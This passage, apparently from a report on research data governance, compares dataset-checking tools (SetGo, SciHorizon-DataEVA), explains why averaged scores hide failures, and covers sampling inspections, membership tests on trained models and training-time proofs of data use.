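Auditors do not have time to read every record, but software can look for gaps first. In *SetGo*, Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026) present a free tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, released in July. (Sean Wilkinson, the lead author, is a different person from Mark Wilkinson, who led the paper on the FAIR principles.) Before a dataset is published, SetGo compares the file that describes it with one of three built-in rule sets.

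| Rule set | What it requires |
|---|---|
| MINIMAL | Basic descriptive fields |
| STANDARD | A licence, provenance and information on data quality |
| STRICT | A FAIR score of at least 0.7, complete provenance and a published licence |

The tool looks up the licence in SPDX, a standard catalogue of licence names. It was tested on descriptions of four scientific datasets, covering climate, proteins, materials and nuclear fusion. Their FAIR scores rose from between 52 and 57 per cent to between 81 and 91 per cent after a scientist supplied the missing answers. All four then met the STANDARD rules, and three met the STRICT ones. The protein data did not meet the STRICT rules because the terms inherited from the Protein Data Bank matched no standard licence name. The laboratory's staff had to review those terms, which is the right outcome when a checker cannot judge a case.

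When SetGo reads only a dataset's description, it takes under a tenth of a second, even for a 106-terabyte fusion dataset, because it never opens the data. In the published example, a scientist types in an identifier, the licence CC BY 4.0 and the name of a source, and a climate dataset's score rises from 57 to 91 per cent. SetGo confirms that CC BY 4.0 is a real licence but doesn't check whether the dataset carries it. The main fault Mahari and colleagues found in text collections was wrong licence labels. SetGo's built-in rules don't cover consent or misuse, but users can write their own. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that scores rose partly because datasets were improved to suit the tool's own scoring.

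Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-DataEVA*, also include consent, privacy and dual-use risk under scientific ethics. Their system, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses AI agents to inspect a dataset's files, choose which checks apply, and write new checking software when none exists. They ran it on about 80 datasets, at an average of 22.5 minutes and $7.22 each. Nine experts reviewed its output for 15 of the datasets and rated the accuracy of its scores 4.15 out of 5 on average. They judged whether each score fitted the dataset, which does not establish whether an ethics approval is genuine.

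### Why an average can hide a failure

Both tools combine many results into one number. Suppose an auditor scores the hospital's CT dataset on the four conditions and finds that the waiver does not exist:

```
provenance 95, usage rights 100, consent 0, misuse 90
average = (95 + 100 + 0 + 90) ÷ 4 = 71
```

SetGo labels a dataset "AI-ready" if it reaches 70 per cent on SetGo's own combined score. A dataset of patient records that scored 71 per cent would pass even if nobody had permission to use the records.

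A dataset can get a high total score despite scoring poorly on provenance and licensing. In Liu and colleagues' system, HIGGS, a widely used set of particle physics data, received 78.0 out of 100 overall but 0 for provenance and licensing. MedMNIST v2, a collection of medical images, received 80.2 overall and 55.6 for provenance and licensing. The lowest total in the published results, 51.9, went to a dataset on regional inequality in China that had full marks on all three parts of governance. Ranking by total score would put HIGGS far above that dataset, which may be right for a physicist but would be wrong for a lawyer.

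Missing results can distort an average too. Both tools leave out of the average any item that they cannot assess or that does not apply. A dataset that averages 80 per cent on the 10 items a tool can assess would score 53 per cent if the other five items counted as zero. In Liu and colleagues' results, Google's Covid-19 mobility data have a total score of 85.1 but no governance scores.

A pass-or-fail gate avoids both problems. The dataset must meet all four conditions, and a high mark on one cannot make up for failing another. An item that nobody could assess counts as not yet passed.

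Under SetGo's STRICT rules, a dataset must meet the licence and provenance requirements and reach a FAIR threshold of 0.7, but the FAIR score is an average, so high scores on some items can offset failures on others. The tool gives each of the 15 FAIR items 1 point for non-compliance, 2 for partial compliance and 3 for full compliance. A dataset that complies fully with nine items and fails the other six gets 33 points out of 45, or 0.73, and passes the threshold. The strictness of the rules therefore comes mostly from the separate licence and provenance requirements.

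Gates can reject a good dataset over a missing form, and they give people a reason to fill in a field with anything that passes. Adding a third outcome, "refer to a person", reduces the first problem. Scores are still useful for comparing datasets that have passed every gate, for example to decide which of two is better documented. Liu and colleagues publish the separate scores because different uses have different minimum requirements.

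### Inspecting a sample

Neither logs nor software can show what is on a computer in another institution. Someone has to inspect it, and a steward with hundreds of users can usually inspect only some of them. If a share *p* of the users break the rules and the steward inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one offender is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term in brackets is the chance that one inspected user is following the rules, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* inspected users are.

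Take UK Biobank's roughly 700 unconfirmed deletions. Nobody knows how many of the institutions still have copies, so the table tries three possibilities.

| Share still holding data | Chance that 59 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (70 institutions) | More than 99% | 29 |
| 5% (35 institutions) | 95% | 59 |
| 1% (7 institutions) | 45% | 299 |

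The formula assumes a very large pool, so the real chances of detection for 700 institutions would be slightly higher. The number of inspections needed depends mainly on how rare the offence is and very little on the size of the pool. A steward with 7,000 unconfirmed deletions would also need about 59 inspections to detect an offence rate of 5 per cent.

If the 59 inspections were random and all found nothing, UK Biobank could be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the institutions still held the data, though that could mean as many as 34. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee wants audits where the risk is highest, which should find more offenders per visit but would not give an estimate for the other institutions. A steward can do both by inspecting every high-risk institution and a random sample of the rest.

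The formula also assumes that an inspector always finds a copy if there is one. If inspectors find only half of the copies, the chance of detecting a 5 per cent problem with 59 inspections drops from 95 to 78 per cent, and the steward needs 119 inspections to get back to 95 per cent.

An inspection cannot prove that no copy exists. An inspector can search the institution's servers, backups and cloud accounts, but a copy could also be on a memory stick, on the home laptop of someone who has left, or with a colleague at another university, and the institution may not know about it. The inspector can report only which places they searched, how, and what they found. To help trace copies that inspections miss, a steward can give each project its own participant codes. Such codes gave UK Biobank a lead on one of the Xianyu listings.

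### Checking what went into a model

Auditing is harder when the auditor has a trained model instead of a dataset. Much recent research tries to determine from the outside whether a developer used particular data.

The most direct approach is to test the finished model. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on, and a membership test checks for that difference. Earlier evaluations of these tests were hard to interpret because the training texts often also differed from the others in date or subject. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose data and training order are public. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to add to the training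 data and held back the other. They then compared the resulting model with the released one, which was trained on neither document in any pair.

Even with this ideal comparison, the main test identified only 3.8 per cent of documents that the model had seen once, if the auditor accepted false alarms on 1 per cent of unseen documents. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patient reports, 100 of which a developer had used. The test would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of the flags would be wrong. Documents became much easier to identify when the model had seen them four to eight times, which matters for datasets that circulate in many copies.

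Testing a whole collection works far better than testing a single document, because small differences add up. With 13 pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They would need 14 pairs if the comparison model were trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if they had only the public version from before the last stage of training. Tests with no comparison model did little better than guessing.

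A hospital with thousands of reports could easily supply 87 pairs, but it would lack a comparison model, because outsiders cannot rebuild a commercial model whose recipe is secret. It would also need similar reports that no developer has seen. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) reaches the same result for sound, where tests on single recordings are unreliable but tests on collections work. It recommends that developers keep a clean set of unused data for auditors. Data stewards can do this themselves. If the hospital had kept 100 of its 12,250 scans out of every release, it would have withheld less than 1 per cent of the data and gained a comparison group.

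A positive result is still only statistical evidence that a model was trained on a dataset. *idSCD* (2026) presents a test that uses the model's weights and covers data including medical text, but advises against treating the results as definitive proof in legal or privacy cases. False alarms also become more likely when many owners test the same model. If 100 owners whose data a developer never used each accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, about five will wrongly conclude that their data was used. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports this weakness in tests based on marked data, and adds that proof of use is not proof that permission was lacking. The auditor needs the decision record to check whether permission was given.

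### Proof made during training

Developers can produce much stronger evidence if they start before training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs during training. At every update of the weights, it records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after, and a code for the data used. It stores these in a signed hash chain and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. An outsider can then check whether a particular record was in the training data.

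With the certificate, training a language model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory. If the computing for a run costs $1 million, the certificate would add at most about $190,000, which the developer pays. Without a certificate, an auditor would have to repeat the whole run.

Repeating 1 per cent of updates is also a form of sampling, so the same formula gives a rough estimate of the chance of detection. A developer who secretly used other data in 300 updates would have about a 95 per cent chance of being caught, but one who did so in 10 updates would have only about a 10 per cent chance. The method is therefore better at ruling out large-scale use of a forbidden dataset than brief use of a few sensitive records. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer, who controls the computers, cannot forge the recording software. If training starts from someone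 else's model, the certificate does not cover the data used to train that model.

Zero-knowledge proofs need less trust because they let a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly on particular data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer first publishes codes that commit it to a particular dataset and set of model weights, then answers auditors' questions with proofs. A hospital could use something similar to show that a training set contained none of the 41 opted-out patients, without showing anyone the set.

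The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new data, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take a powerful processor 33 to 67 hours. Checking the proofs takes seconds at most.

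Trusted hardware is another option. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and certify to an outsider which program ran. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside such an area is often impractical, so the paper's design uses a small trusted core to check samples of the work done on faster, ordinary processors.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
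|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the finished model | A collection was probably used | Small, once a good comparison model exists | The comparison model and the unused records |
| Training Witnesses | Which data went into a recorded run | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | That nobody can forge the recording software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A step ran correctly on fixed data | About 1,000 times the step | Standard cryptography |
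| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on the chip | Depends on how much runs in the sealed area | The chip's maker |

All the methods that work during training show which data were used, but not whether anyone had the right to use them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification "hollow without credible claims about the data". The decision record can provide these claims if it contains the same code for the dataset as the training certificate. An auditor who finds the code for version 1.0.0 in both knows that the university trained on the scans the hospital approved, and can then check the approval row by row.

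### Who audits, who pays and what becomes public

The people with the best access to the evidence often have an incentive not to find violations. A steward knows its users and usually has a contractual right to inspect them, but every offender it finds also exposes a failure in its own vetting. If an institution chooses and pays its own audit firm, the firm wants to be hired again. Regulators are more independent, and the AI Act will let them demand a developer's documentation, but they have many other duties. A workable compromise is for stewards to pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random.

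Inspections need not be expensive. If each one costs £5,000 (an illustrative figure), 59 of them cost £295,000, or about £10 for each researcher on UK Biobank's platform. Stewards could add this to the access fee and charge poorer institutions less. Checking every dataset would cost much more, even with software. ScienceDB, a Chinese repository, has more than 15 million datasets, and running Liu and colleagues' system on all of them at $7.22 each would cost about $108 million. It makes more sense to run cheap checks on every new dataset and save the expensive ones for datasets that people want to use on patients or in products.

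A hospital can publish much of a dataset's record without exposing anyone. The public part could contain the dataset's version and top code, the approved use, the expiry dates and the job titles of the people who signed. Only auditors would receive the waiver letter and the contracts. The list of 41 patients would stay in the hospital, where an auditor can search it.

Published codes can reveal private information. If the hospital published a checksum for every scan, anyone with a copy of one patient's original file could test whether that patient was in the dataset, unless de-identification had changed the file. Publishing only the top code of a Merkle tree prevents this. A short answer can also be guessed from its code. Someone who sees the code for a patient's consent answer can calculate the codes for "consent: yes" and "consent: no" and see which one matches, so the hospital should add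 a long random number to the answer before calculating its code, and give that number only to auditors.

Audit results should be public too, including the number of inspections, how the auditor chose them, and how many found a problem. A statement that "no breaches were found" means little without these details. If a steward's users break the rules in one case out of five, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that two inspections find no breaches.
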